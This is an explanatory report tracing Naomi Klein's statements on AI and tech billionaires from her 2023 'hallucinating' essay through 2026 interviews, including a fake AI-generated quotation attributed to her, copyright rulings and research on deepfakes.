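# Naomi Klein's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI and Big Tech, 2023–2025

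## What had Klein written about AI, and which records of her speech are reliable?

Naomi Klein is a Canadian author and journalist who has written since the 1990s about corporate power, crises and climate change. *No Logo* (2000) examined how companies turned themselves into brands and moved manufacturing elsewhere. *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) argued that governments and businesses use disasters to push through policies that people would otherwise resist, and *This Changes Everything* (2014) argued that capitalism is at odds with protecting the climate. She now teaches climate justice at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. Her faculty page, UBC's *Naomi Klein*, lists some earlier journalism on technology companies, including "Screen New Deal", written for The Intercept in May 2020. Between 2023 and 2025 she talked about artificial intelligence and the companies that sell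 it on radio and television, in podcasts and on stage.

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of human work to produce new text, images, sound or code. A chatbot of this kind builds its answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can write fluent sentences that are false. The industry calls these "hallucinations", a word that ordinarily refers to a person seeing or hearing something that isn't there.

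### The essay of May 2023

Klein's main written statement on AI, *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are* (Klein, 2023), appeared in the Guardian on 8 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. It began with the industry's use of "hallucinate" for chatbot errors. Klein described a chatbot that, when asked to define something that doesn't exist, supplies a convincing definition with made-up footnotes. She quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, admitting that nobody in the field had solved the problem, and agreed with him. She asked why the companies had not settled for "glitches" or "algorithmic junk". Her answer, as the technology blog ArnoldIT summarised it in *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023), was that a human and faintly mystical word helps maintain a myth in which AI is humanity's salvation. Calling an error a hallucination flatters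 the product, because only something with a mind can hallucinate.

She then applied the word to the executives, who she said were the ones imagining the benefits they promised. Romero (2023), in *AI's Greatest Lie*, a newsletter piece from the same week, praised this move and was equally suspicious of the term "artificial intelligence". He called it probably the least accurate name the field could have, and said it was the reason for the field's success.

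Klein rejected four promises in particular:

- that AI will solve the climate crisis
- that it will bring wise government
- that the technology companies can be trusted to run it
- that it will free people from drudgery

Klein's reply to the first promise was that governments already know broadly what to do about the climate, but the people who profit from fossil fuels stand in the way, and more intelligence does not remove them. She reasoned about government in much the same way. Emergent AGI's *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* (2023) reproduces her figure for lobbying in Washington, where the top technology companies had spent a record $70 million the year before, more than the oil and gas sector. If politicians decide badly because lobbying money influences them, a better adviser will not help much, and the companies offering the adviser are among those paying. This argument is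 also relevant to the third promise.

Klein answered the fourth claim with a business history. She said the chatbots of 2023 were in the "faux-socialism stage", when a company gives a product away, or nearly, and talks about the public good. Once people depend on the product, the company starts making money from them. On this view, the free chatbots were no evidence of how the companies would behave later.

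Klein saw the promises as cover for a theft. The web developer Bjarnason, in his note on *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are* (2023), quoted her central accusation on the day the essay appeared: "the wealthiest companies in history unilaterally seizing the sum total of human knowledge". Klein meant the use of people's writing and pictures as training material without their consent, which may or may not be theft in law.

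In the essay, as ArnoldIT reports it, Klein also concedes that AI could help to end poverty, eliminate disease and reverse climate change in a society organised around people's well-being and the protection of the Earth. Her argument therefore does not depend on AI being useless, and a more capable model would not refute it. This makes the argument harder to test. A model whose benefits spread widely while the present companies own it would count against her.

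Klein wanted companies to disclose the data they train on and delete models built on misused data, and she wanted people to refuse to use the products. The first two remedies need a regulator or a court, but readers in 2023 could act on the third immediately and on their own.

Klein and the writer and organiser Astra Taylor published "The rise of end times fascism" in the Guardian on 13 April 2025. Klein's faculty page credits her with 75 per cent of the essay and Taylor with 25. AI is one part of the essay's larger argument that very powerful people are preparing for a collapse they are speeding up.

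### What survives of her speech

Klein published *Doppelganger*, her book about being mistaken for the writer Naomi Wolf, in September 2023, and interviews about it make up much of the record. The Intercept published a transcript of her live conversation with Ryan Grim in Washington (2023). Other transcripts come from Democracy Now!, the daily US news programme, and from Laura Flanders & Friends, which published one of *Naomi Klein Tackling the Doppelganger Disinformation Lies* (2023). The New York broadcaster WNYC has transcripts of *Naomi Klein's Trip to the Mirror World*, with Brooke Gladstone, and *Naomi Klein Speaks with Jia Tolentino about "Doppelganger"*.

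Transcripts are good evidence of what Klein said, but they can contain errors. In the transcript of *How the Mirror World Distorts Our Reality*, an episode of technology critic Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she appears to talk about "Ben and Ben Carlson". From the context, she almost certainly said Bannon and Tucker Carlson, the two right-wing broadcasters. The best-known lines on AI in the Democracy Now! interview of September 2023 come from a short video that was made to go with the book and played before Klein came on. They sound scripted, so they should probably count as writing in any comparison of how she speaks and how she writes.

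Recordings of other appearances include Los Angeles Public Library's *Doppelganger* (2023), an 80-minute conversation with the writer Cory Doctorow; WNYC's *Navigating the 'Mirror World'* (2023), from Brian Lehrer's radio show; and a talk that Vancouver Writers Fest released as a podcast. The festival's description of the talk mentions AI-generated content that blurs the genuine and the spurious, but it doesn't establish what Klein said on stage.

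The two 2025 appearances that dealt most directly with AI are in this group. One is a video conversation with Marx for Klein's series "Unshocked", titled *How AI is Draining our Real World* (2025) on Klein's site and *Silicon Valley's AI Coup* on Zeteo, which hosts it. Zeteo quotes the phrase about draining the real world without naming the speaker, so it could be Klein's or Marx's. The other is a university discussion, the UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *AI and the Politics of Extraction Panel* (2025), and a recording is on YouTube, according to UBC's *Public Discussion*. The interviews from that year with full transcripts are mostly about fascism, with AI as one part of it.

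Print interviews need a little more care. Castle interviewed Klein for the news site Capital & Main before a lecture in Los Angeles and edited the conversation for brevity and clarity, so the published wording may not be exactly what Klein said.

A few dates are uncertain. The Centre for Climate Justice's event page lists the panel for Thursday 20 November 2025, with a time and a room, but the Centre's later round-up, *AI and the Future of Extractive Politics* (2026), dates it to 22 November. The 22nd was a Saturday, and the event page is the more reliable source. Marx's page for the Tech Won't Save Us episode shows no date, but the directory Metacast lists it under 4 January 2024. Castle's interview mentions the singer Katy Perry's flight on Jeff Bezos's rocket as something people had just watched, which places the interview in the second half of April 2025.

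| Date | Host | Format | What the host offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | Los Angeles Public Library | Public talk | Recording |
| 12 September 2023 | WNYC | Radio interview | Recording |
| 13 September 2023 (published 15 September) | The Intercept | Live event, podcast | Transcript |
| 14 September 2023 | Democracy Now! | Television and radio | Transcript |
| September 2023 | Laura Flanders & Friends | Television interview | Transcript |
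| 2023 | Vancouver Writers Fest | Festival talk, podcast | Recording |
| 4 January 2024 (directory date) | Tech Won't Save Us | Podcast | Transcript |
| 14 April 2025 (date on Klein's site) | Zeteo | Video conversation | Video preview |
| April 2025 (inferred) | Castle | Print interview | Edited text |
| 5 May 2025 | Democracy Now! | Television and radio | Transcript |
| 2 June 2025 (first aired) | Laura Flanders & Friends | Television, with Astra Taylor | Transcript |
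| 20 November 2025 | UBC Centre for Climate Justice | University panel | Recording |

The only entry for 2024 came out on January 4, so Klein and Marx probably recorded it in 2023, and they talked far more about social media, surveillance and personal branding than about generative AI. Klein's attention had moved to other subjects. Of the six articles from 2024 that UBC selects for her page, five concern Israel and Gaza and the sixth is about the novelist Arundhati Roy. "Unshocked" was also a series about Israel and Zionism at the time, and ZNetwork carried an episode on the boycott movement in September 2024. Any claim about what Klein said about AI in 2024 therefore needs an unusually good source, though none of this shows that she had changed her mind about AI or that she never mentioned it that year.

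### The invented quotation of July 2026

On Thursday 30 July 2026 Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, read out an attack on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and wrongly attributed it to Klein. The words came from a viral graphic in which Altman talks of freeing people from menial work and Klein answers, in substance, that he took humanity's writing without permission or payment and is selling it back. Neither of them had said this, and AI had generated both the text and the picture of them. Goodman corrected the error the next day in Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026), with Klein as her guest for the last minutes of the show.

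Klein did not think the graphic was malicious, and she said it was "based on real things I said", mixed and matched. It had fooled many of her closest friends and colleagues. When she first saw it, she too thought the words were her own, because she had said very similar things.

That last remark matters for anyone who quotes Klein. People usually check a quotation informally by asking whether it sounds like the person, and here Klein herself got the wrong answer. The accusation in the fake resembles the one in the 2023 essay, which is presumably why it spread so widely. But a quotation can match her known views without her having said it, so confirming one requires a recording, a transcript from the host or a text she published.

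Searching online may not settle whether a quotation is real either. Klein told Goodman that she had searched that morning for "theft tech", a phrase she knew she had used and credits to Taylor. Gemini, Google's AI, led her to other AI-made material as the source of the false quotation. She called this a feedback loop, and a reading on a respected news programme could easily have become part of it. The programme's transcript of the first broadcast, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026), contains neither the quotation nor the correction.

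Klein wanted the law to force companies to label AI-generated work. She also mentioned the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, who faces a worse version of the problem. Videos show an imitation of him, accent included, commenting on the day's news, and he cannot get them taken down. She had told Marx on *Tech Won't Save Us* about an older error, that the internet dates *No Logo* to 1999 instead of 2000, and said she had given up correcting people.

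Journalists have also produced false quotations of this sort. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Vandermeersch, a fellow at the European publisher Mediahuis, attributed invented remarks to eight commentators, academics and journalists, and that fifteen of his fifty-three newsletter posts contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations. A seemingly harmless example involves Klein. When she started a newsletter in 2026 to defend what she called the "intensely human work of thinking", the climate writer Revkin welcomed her in *Naomi Klein Joins the Substack Wild Rumpus*, which included a Gemini-written summary of an old video debate of hers, with phrases of hers in quotation marks. Revkin disclosed that Gemini had written it, and the phrases may well be accurate, but nobody should quote them without checking the video.

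## What did she say about AI while touring with Doppelganger, 2023–24?

In a short film that Democracy Now! played before interviewing her the week *Doppelganger* came out, Klein called artificial intelligence "a mirroring and mimicry machine". She said people feed in the words, ideas and images that humanity has produced, and the programs return something that feels uncannily lifelike but is "a forgery of life". Klein credited the film's director, the video artist Colby Richardson, on air, but she didn't discuss AI in the live interview that followed. The broadcaster Laura Flanders used the same narration in an interview with Klein that month, so it appears in both transcripts.

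The film shows how her subject had shifted since May. In the 2023 essay, she wrote about what AI's makers promised and whose work they had taken. In her book about doubles, she treated AI as another way to copy a person, alongside her discussion of the selves people perform online, the profiles companies keep on them, and the other Naomi. She told Ryan Grim, in a conversation published by The Intercept, that the double would help her "get into AI", along with branding and data mining. On a literary podcast, Between the Covers' *Naomi Klein : Doppelganger : Part One* (2023), she said it let her write "a little bit about AI".

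Klein talked about AI only a little on the tour, too. She doesn't bring up generative AI in either of the WNYC interviews, though one of them is a shortened broadcast version. Nor does she in her October conversation with andrea bennett (2023), *'A Grift Only Works If You've Got Customers'*, for the Canadian news site The Tyee. WNYC repeated one interview in 2024, and the host signed off by announcing a programme on AI and journalism, which could mislead someone searching for what Klein said about AI that year. Publicity could mislead them too. The organisers of a Chicago talk, *Naomi Klein in Conversation with V (Eve Ensler)* (2023), listed it under a sponsored series named for artificial intelligence, which is little evidence of what she said.

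### The digital golem

Her fullest discussion of technology on the tour was with Paris Marx on Tech Won't Save Us. Marx described trying to delete old teenage accounts and getting stuck on forgotten usernames and passwords. Klein said this was like having a doppelganger, or more exactly a "digital golem". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life and may lose control of. She contrasted the self a person curates online with the one technology companies hold, which lumbers around out of that person's control. Marx brought up advertisers' profiles, which can be very accurate in one place and baffling in another. Klein had seen a mild example of profiling the day before, when she watched one YouTube video for research and the site kept offering her more of the same.

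All of this is about social media and data collection. A company builds a profile from what someone clicks, buys and watches, and uses it to guess what to show that person next. If the profile is inaccurate, the person might see irrelevant advertisements. Nobody else needs to see the profile or find it convincing, whereas an AI imitation of someone's voice or prose does its damage when other people take it for the real thing. If the imitation is accurate, it can make them believe the person said something they never said.

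Klein connected AI with doppelgangers on Between the Covers, but only in passing. She said technology companies already make golems of us, "and now AIs of us", whether or not we decide that's a good idea. She had just heard of a company called Doppel that would make AI doubles of its customers. She was more direct in July 2026, after Democracy Now! had fallen for the invented quotation, telling the programme that companies were "creating digital doppelgangers of us, trying to monetize our identities".

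Her best story about a machine misidentifying someone involves much simpler software. She told Laura Flanders about a man who had accused her online of comparing Covid vaccines to the yellow star, though the article he linked to had Naomi Wolf's name in the headline. When Klein asked whether he was sure, he looked again and blamed autocomplete. She concluded that the two names had appeared together so often on the platform that its software now suggested hers, and that any denial would only pair them again. An embarrassed man's excuse is weak evidence of what the software did, and Klein thought he had also read too fast. But the loop she described is plausible, and a chatbot could make a similar mistake because it also learns from which words appear together.

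The algorithm "is not smart", she added, even though people call it intelligence. She had long complained about the industry's vocabulary, including "hallucination", but researchers were using that word long before companies sold chatbots. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* used it in 2000 for a useful technique, in which software fills in plausible detail in a blurred picture. By 2018 other researchers were using it for captions that mention objects missing from the image. So it is unlikely that anyone coined the term to make a product sound as if it had a mind. But Klein asked why the companies had settled on this word, and they could have chosen a plainer one when they began talking to the public. The history weakens her account of their motive more than her account of the word's effect.

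### Business model or technology?

Marx offered Klein two explanations for the spread of conspiracy beliefs online: platforms push people towards extreme material because it keeps them watching, and people who are struggling go looking for answers. Klein thought the platforms were "pretty important", but only in combination with insecurity and inequality. Then she said, "I don't think it's the tech that matters." She thought the business model mattered, including what she called the business of the self, in which people market themselves because they have little else to rely on.

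She called this the latest phase of enclosure, a word that originally meant landowners fencing off common land as private property. Klein said the companies have now fenced in friendship, argument and political organising. She remembered a childhood that left no record beyond some pictures in a drawer and scribbles in a journal. She also compared terms-of-service agreements to the trade deals she had campaigned against around 2000, which were as long as phone books and relied on nobody reading them. Campaigners had responded by holding teach-ins and reading the deals together, and she thought that might be worth trying again.

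This is persuasive as an account of social media because she explains how the money changes behaviour. On Democracy Now! she described platforms where the first person to make the wildest claim gains followers and can turn them into paying subscribers. She told bennett that she had never seen so many people make a business out of conspiracy as during Covid. But she also said that the sellers need buyers, and that we should pay more attention to why there are so many buyers.

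She didn't apply the argument to generative AI in that interview, and it only partly carries over. A chatbot will sometimes produce false sentences no matter who owns it, and someone can fake a voice with a free model on a home computer without any company earning money from it. Klein's film describes AI by what the machine does and doesn't mention how its owner makes money. But the business model does affect whether a company asks permission before training, whether it labels the output and how hard it pushes the product.

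Enclosure is also an awkward comparison for AI. Villagers who lose a common can no longer graze animals on it, but people can still read a novel after a company has trained a model on it. Any loss has to come later, for example when machine-written books take the novelist's readers.

### Vaccine passports and the fear of replacement

Klein told Marx that one episode had convinced her to write something longer. In 2021 Wolf made a video about the phone apps that showed whether someone had been vaccinated. By Klein's account, Wolf claimed the apps would bring China's social credit system to the United States and let the government know where people went, whom they met and even what they said in their living rooms. The video went viral. Wolf appeared on Tucker Carlson's show and then, dozens of times, on Steve Bannon's.

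Liberals on Twitter replied, "Wait till you hear about cell phones." Klein laughed, felt smug and possibly retweeted it. Then she realized the joke implied that everyone already knew about the surveillance and was fine with it, which she wasn't. The apps couldn't listen to conversations, but phones do reveal their owners' locations, and companies trade in that information. Wolf and Bannon had attached a reasonable fear entirely to one app, so anyone who refused the app could stop worrying. Klein said Bannon had no plan to regulate the companies, and she pointed to his role in Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

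On Between the Covers, she said it was a bad idea to make technology like the apps a condition of entering public places, though she didn't think it was fascism. She worried that people on the left had stopped asking questions about it once the right was asking them.

AI comes into this through Bannon's interest in transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. His show has a transhumanism correspondent. Klein told Grim that Bannon talks a lot about technology replacing the human, and she wondered whether her own side was speaking to those fears at all. She joked that politics works like a trademark, which the owner can lose by not using it. Her remarks about Bannon were the closest she came on the tour to a political argument about AI, and they came before the owners of the big technology companies allied themselves with Trump.

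Surveillance is an odd example of the left going silent, because critics were already discussing it. Klein had assigned Shoshana Zuboff's book on the subject to her students before the pandemic, and she told Marx that the podcast had been covering it for years. She thinks the left lacked a mass movement that frightened people could join. That claim is narrower and probably better, but her evidence is mostly hundreds of hours of listening to Bannon, which can show what he offered his audience but not that the same people would have joined a privacy campaign run by the left.

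### Is it theft?

Klein's May essay centered on the charge of theft, but she hardly made it on the tour. At the Intercept event, an audience member called Natasha said that wealthy companies were collecting human history as data and AI was repurposing it, and asked how a writer should compete. Klein answered with something the novelist Arundhati Roy had told her twenty years earlier, that writers can't control what happens to their ideas once they release them. People do awful things with them and also wonderful things. Klein said there was a lot of beauty in that, and didn't mention permission or payment.

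The two positions are compatible, although this sounds like a retreat. Roy was talking about ideas, which copyright has never protected. Copyright protects the particular words, which a company copies in full when it trains a model. A writer can let go of the ideas in a book and still object when a company copies the book without asking. Klein didn't draw that distinction that evening.

Besides the lack of consent, she objected in the essay that companies had locked people's work inside private products and then aimed those products at the same people's livelihoods. The companies' main defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The companies say their use is "transformative" because a model learns patterns from books and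 doesn't republish them.

American trial judges began to rule on this in 2025, and they did not all agree:

- In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Bibas rejected the defence. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, though not a generative one.
- In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.
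- Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a flood of machine-written competitors could ruin the market for human work.

Chhabria's reasoning is close to Klein's complaint about livelihoods. Alsup's ruling supports a narrower claim, that a company obtained the books wrongly. The settlement paid for books on an agreed list and left Anthropic's models in use, whereas Klein had wanted companies to delete models built on misused data. The settlement also paid nothing to the people whose posts and pictures are part of what she called the sum of human knowledge.

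Klein's phrase "mimicry machine" raises the question of whether a model contains copies of what it learned from, which European courts have considered. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the image model did not store the pictures and so was not itself an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, and it treated this as copying. The cases involved different laws and models, so both courts may be right. But Klein's phrase fits a model that repeats lyrics much better than one that has only learned a style.

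### Do AI fakes change what people believe?

Klein also claimed in the film that AI makes it ever harder to tell the authentic from the synthetic. This was already true of faces by 2022, when Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones, and rated the fake faces as slightly more trustworthy.

People can fail to spot a fake without changing their minds because of it. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which about 2,000 people in Britain watched versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. More of them were left unsure than were fooled, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Klein describes something similar in the film, where people who once disagreed about a shared reality now disagree about which parts of it are real.

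This kind of doubt can help people who have something to hide. In a 2024 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this "liar's dividend" on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had seen it on video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was cheap and common, so video may no longer offer that protection.

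Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, partly because false stories were already plentiful and demand limited their spread. Klein said much the same to bennett about conspiracy sellers and their customers. Her own story also supports this sceptical view, since people confused her with Wolf for more than a decade because they read carelessly, which didn't require AI.

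The labels she asked for in 2026 have a drawback. Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people were less willing to believe a headline labeled as AI-generated, even when it was true or a person had written it. Labeling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

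## How did she connect AI to tech billionaires and the far right in 2025?

When Klein was promoting *Doppelganger* in 2023, Steve Bannon's listeners and the owners of Silicon Valley were mostly on different sides. In January 2025, the heads of Amazon, Google and Meta sat near the front at Donald Trump's second inauguration. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and was Trump's largest donor, went to work for the new government. Klein, who had spent 2023 asking whether the AI companies' promises were true, began asking what the companies' owners expected to happen to the world.

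Klein and Astra Taylor connected AI to tech billionaires and the far right through the idea of "end times fascism". On *end times fascism*, her web page for their 2026 book, Klein defines it as the ideology of people who make the world unlivable and then try to protect themselves from the results. The phrase comes from their 2025 essay, which opens by describing rich people founding their own high-tech fiefdoms.

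### Escaping a world they are wrecking

Klein explained the idea most fully on Democracy Now! on 5 May 2025. She thought the item-by-item comparisons scholars often make between Trump and Mussolini or Hitler were useful but likely to miss what is new. She said fascism always tries to resolve a crisis of its own time. In 1930s Germany, the crisis was military humiliation and the Depression. Today, she argued, it is an economy at war with life on Earth, and elites understand this "whether they admit it or not". Yet they are extracting more than ever, and AI gives them another reason to because it needs a lot of energy, water and minerals.

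In Klein's account, tech billionaires and the far right both plan to escape. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos invest in space, while Trump's nationalist supporters want a fortress country that keeps migrants out. Klein had noticed that the commercials on Steve Bannon's show sell gold and 90-day supplies of ready-to-eat meals. She counted AI among these escape plans, describing it as "willing to sacrifice this animate world in order to build an artificial world".

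AI's connection to this is not obvious, because AI can't shelter anyone from a flood. Taylor explained the connection better on Laura Flanders & Friends, in an episode that aired on 2 June. She said Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had told Congress that the industry must burn so much energy because it is creating something higher than humanity. She asked who he was to say that "we should all be sacrificed for the machine". AI therefore adds to the damage and also gives its builders something they may value more than what they are damaging.

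Klein compared all this to the Rapture, the belief among some evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before catastrophe strikes everyone else. She said that some of Trump's officials believe it literally, and named Mike Huckabee and Pete Hegseth. In the secular version, money or citizenship saves people, who take refuge in a bunker, a colony on Mars or a walled country. She was comparing stories, and told Goodman that she wasn't describing "a coherent agenda". That caution was sensible because many stories have a chosen few who survive, and two groups can tell the same one while wanting incompatible things.

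### Exit

Libertarians have long wanted places where they can set their own taxes and regulations, a goal Klein said they increasingly call "exit". She described exit as an extension of the free trade zone. Her main example was the ten "freedom cities" that Trump proposed while campaigning in 2023, which lobbyists now wanted him to deliver. Some supporters call the idea "tech Zionism", because they see Israel as proof that people can start a country from a book.

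On Laura Flanders's programme, Klein added that the same people are worried about climate change and pandemics, so a private city also protects them from the consequences of their own business. She mentioned Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, and said that people behind it had become interested in Greenland. She said Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, is almost always among the funders. Thiel gave his reasons in a 2009 essay, where he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," and looked for a way out in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea.

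Klein's newest example was Starbase, in southern Texas. Two days before the Democracy Now! interview, its residents had voted 212 to 6 to become a city, and Flanders reported that nearly all eligible voters were SpaceX employees or their relatives. Starbase is still a municipality under Texas law, and its residents owe federal taxes. Klein compared it to older company towns and to Canada's beginnings under the Hudson's Bay Company.

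Próspera shows how much a private city depends on the country around it. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, its supreme court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and the company has been seeking billions of dollars in compensation through international arbitration. In New Zealand, a council refused Thiel permission to build a lodge in 2022. These men plainly want to escape some laws, but they have had little success so far.

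AI is also an awkward business for anyone trying to escape government, because it needs power lines, building permits, export rules and, increasingly, government customers. In her April conversation with Paris Marx, Klein described the companies moving towards government.

### AI in Musk's cost-cutting

That conversation came out on 14 April, the day after the essay. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which was cutting federal staff and spending. Its leaders were pursuing what Zeteo calls an "AI-first" strategy. Klein talked about aid workers, federal workers sent home without notice and researchers who had lost their funding. If there was a plan, she said, "it seems to be to replace them with chatbots".

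She was right that DOGE was using AI, but in 2025 its better-documented use was in deciding what to cut. In June, ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used an AI tool to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool misread some contracts worth about $35,000 as worth $34 million. The General Services Administration gave its staff a chatbot while it was cutting jobs, but for tasks such as drafting emails. About 300,000 people left the federal workforce that year, many through resignation offers, and such a chatbot could not have done most of their work.

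Klein also told Marx that the technology companies were becoming "openly" an arm of the defence or security state. Later evidence supports her claim. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

She returned to the cuts in a Rolling Stone interview with Tim Dickinson, "What They Want Is Absolutely Everything", which Reader Supported News reposted. The interview appeared between 28 April, the date of the Canadian election she discusses, and 11 May, when the blogger Andrew Pam linked to it. Dickinson asked how people who had grown rich from research could support an attack on it. Klein said they had "wild fantasies" that AI would cure cancer or fix the climate without the scientists. "This is mainly just a story of rationalization," she said. "I don't think they really believe that."

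Klein had heard similar reasoning in 2011 from Joseph Bast, then head of the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against climate policy. He told her that his colleagues had realised climate science would justify almost any regulation if it was true, so they "took another look at the science". Klein argued that Musk, Thiel and Schmidt don't deny climate change, so they need a different excuse, and that AI gives them one as well as a way to make money.

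### A split in Trump's coalition

Before her April lecture at UCLA, Klein told Castle that the technology industry "cares about one thing and one thing only right now": AI. Many people had voted for Trump because they thought he would bring jobs home and stand up to big companies, but he had then allied himself with the industry that she thought most threatened their work. She called this a "monumental bait-and-switch" and wanted the left to use it to win over some of his voters, as Bannon had won over some of the Democrats'.

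She went too far in saying that Trump never ran on AI, because the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. But she was right about the split. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a measure restricting state regulation of AI. Bannon and several Republican governors had campaigned against the measure. The vote is probably the best evidence for any of her claims about AI that spring, and it doesn't depend on what billionaires privately believe about the future.

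Klein also told Castle that men as rich as Bezos and Musk "truly believe that they're gods". She explained their anger to Dickinson in the same way, saying they can't bear governments or employees telling them what to do. This differs from attributing their behavior to despair, because someone who has given up on the world wouldn't need to control it, though a person could presumably want both power and a refuge.

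### How the interviews differ from the essay

The essay's wording on motive is a little more careful. AlterNet's *'Treasonous': Naomi Klein reveals how billionaires are 'provoking' societal collapse* quotes the essay's version of Noah's ark, in which the billionaires build the arks and "appear to be doing their best to cause the flood". On Democracy Now!, Klein said without that hedge that they were "actively fueling" the fires, and added, "They don't believe in the future, is the bottom line."

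Klein also gives AI more prominence in interviews than in the essay. The programme page for Laura Flanders & Friends quotes the essay's list of industries behind Trump's economic project, which puts AI last, after fossil fuels, weapons and cryptocurrency. In the interviews, she describes AI as the next bubble and as the reason this politics is coming out of Silicon Valley. She told Flanders that "everybody involved knows" AI is incompatible with any of the climate targets. Google and Microsoft still had targets for 2030 at the time. Klein may have thought these were insincere, but she offered no evidence of what everybody involved knew.

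Her best addition was the idea of motivated reasoning, which she developed with Dickinson. It requires only that people believe what suits their investments, not that they want the world to end.

### Does she think AI could kill everyone?

Klein took the risk that AI could cause human extinction as a premise of her argument in the 2023 essay, and she has not ruled it out in any of these interviews. She cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and a slightly different question produced a median of 5 per cent. Klein found the 10 per cent figure chilling and asked how people could justify building something they thought so dangerous. She answered that they relied on the promised benefits, which she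 considered hallucinations.

By 2025 it had almost disappeared. Klein told Castle that the billionaire class understands the dangers of pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate, but she did not list AI among them. Dickinson remarked that there was no evidence that a hyper-intelligent AI "can even be called into existence". Klein neither agreed nor disagreed, and talked instead about the AI bubble and the money behind it.

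She returned to the subject on Democracy Now! in September 2026. She said the AI companies really had unleashed a killer monster that had escaped their control, but it was a human, the president of the United States. In a note the next day, Klein (2026) called this "a new theory". It works as a joke about power, and perhaps as a serious point about whom the industry had helped, but it leaves open whether software could also escape.

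Klein does treat the promise of paradise as ideology. The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026) quotes her on Sam Altman "summoning a digital god" and covering the world with data centres in the belief that utopia will follow. She called this the same story as the Rapture, and said it teaches people "to not fear what we should fear". So she has set the extinction risk aside without rejecting it. Taylor still uses it. In *'They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them'* (Alvarez, 2026), she cites executives' estimates of a 10 or 25 per cent chance that their tools will destroy humanity as a sign of end times fascism. This is close to Klein's 2023 argument.

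Other writers on the left disagree about how much attention the risk deserves. On 14 September 2026, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The same day, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Klein's monster remark, made a day later, is closer to Lennard's view, although her 2023 essay was closer to Futrelle's.

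### Have they given up on the world?

Klein's evidence about Altman comes from the 2023 essay, which quoted a list of survival supplies he had given The New Yorker in 2016. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. She thought the list revealed more about his expectations than his interviews did. But he was describing disasters he considered possible, including an engineered virus and an AI that attacks people, and preparing for a disaster doesn't mean expecting it. Klein could fairly reply that Altman, unlike most people who prepare for disasters, also sells technology that could help cause one. Asked about a bunker in 2023, Altman said that none of his preparations would help if advanced AI went wrong.

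Thiel fits Klein's thesis best. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Klein told Flanders that Thiel's best guess for the Antichrist was the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, because only a world government could carry out her programme. She told Dickinson that Thiel considers such a government more evil than the effects of climate change. Her summary slightly simplifies his position, since he usually says "someone like Greta". But in lectures that autumn he reportedly named Thunberg alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants governments to stop advanced AI because he thinks it will kill everyone. That supports Klein's reading of Thiel, and it also shows that the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse can be the tech right's enemies.

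Musk is harder to classify. He describes Mars as a backup for humanity, and Amy Goodman brought up his 14 or more children as a sign of the survivalist mood, but having many children seems at least as compatible with believing in the future. Klein told Flanders that the threat of regulation had pushed Musk to the right. It may have, but in 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

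The leaders of AI companies mostly say they expect a wonderful future on this planet. Altman's 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" promises to fix the climate, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that year that AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten. Schmidt said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." This is reckless, because other people would also suffer if he were wrong, but he is still betting that the problem can be solved.

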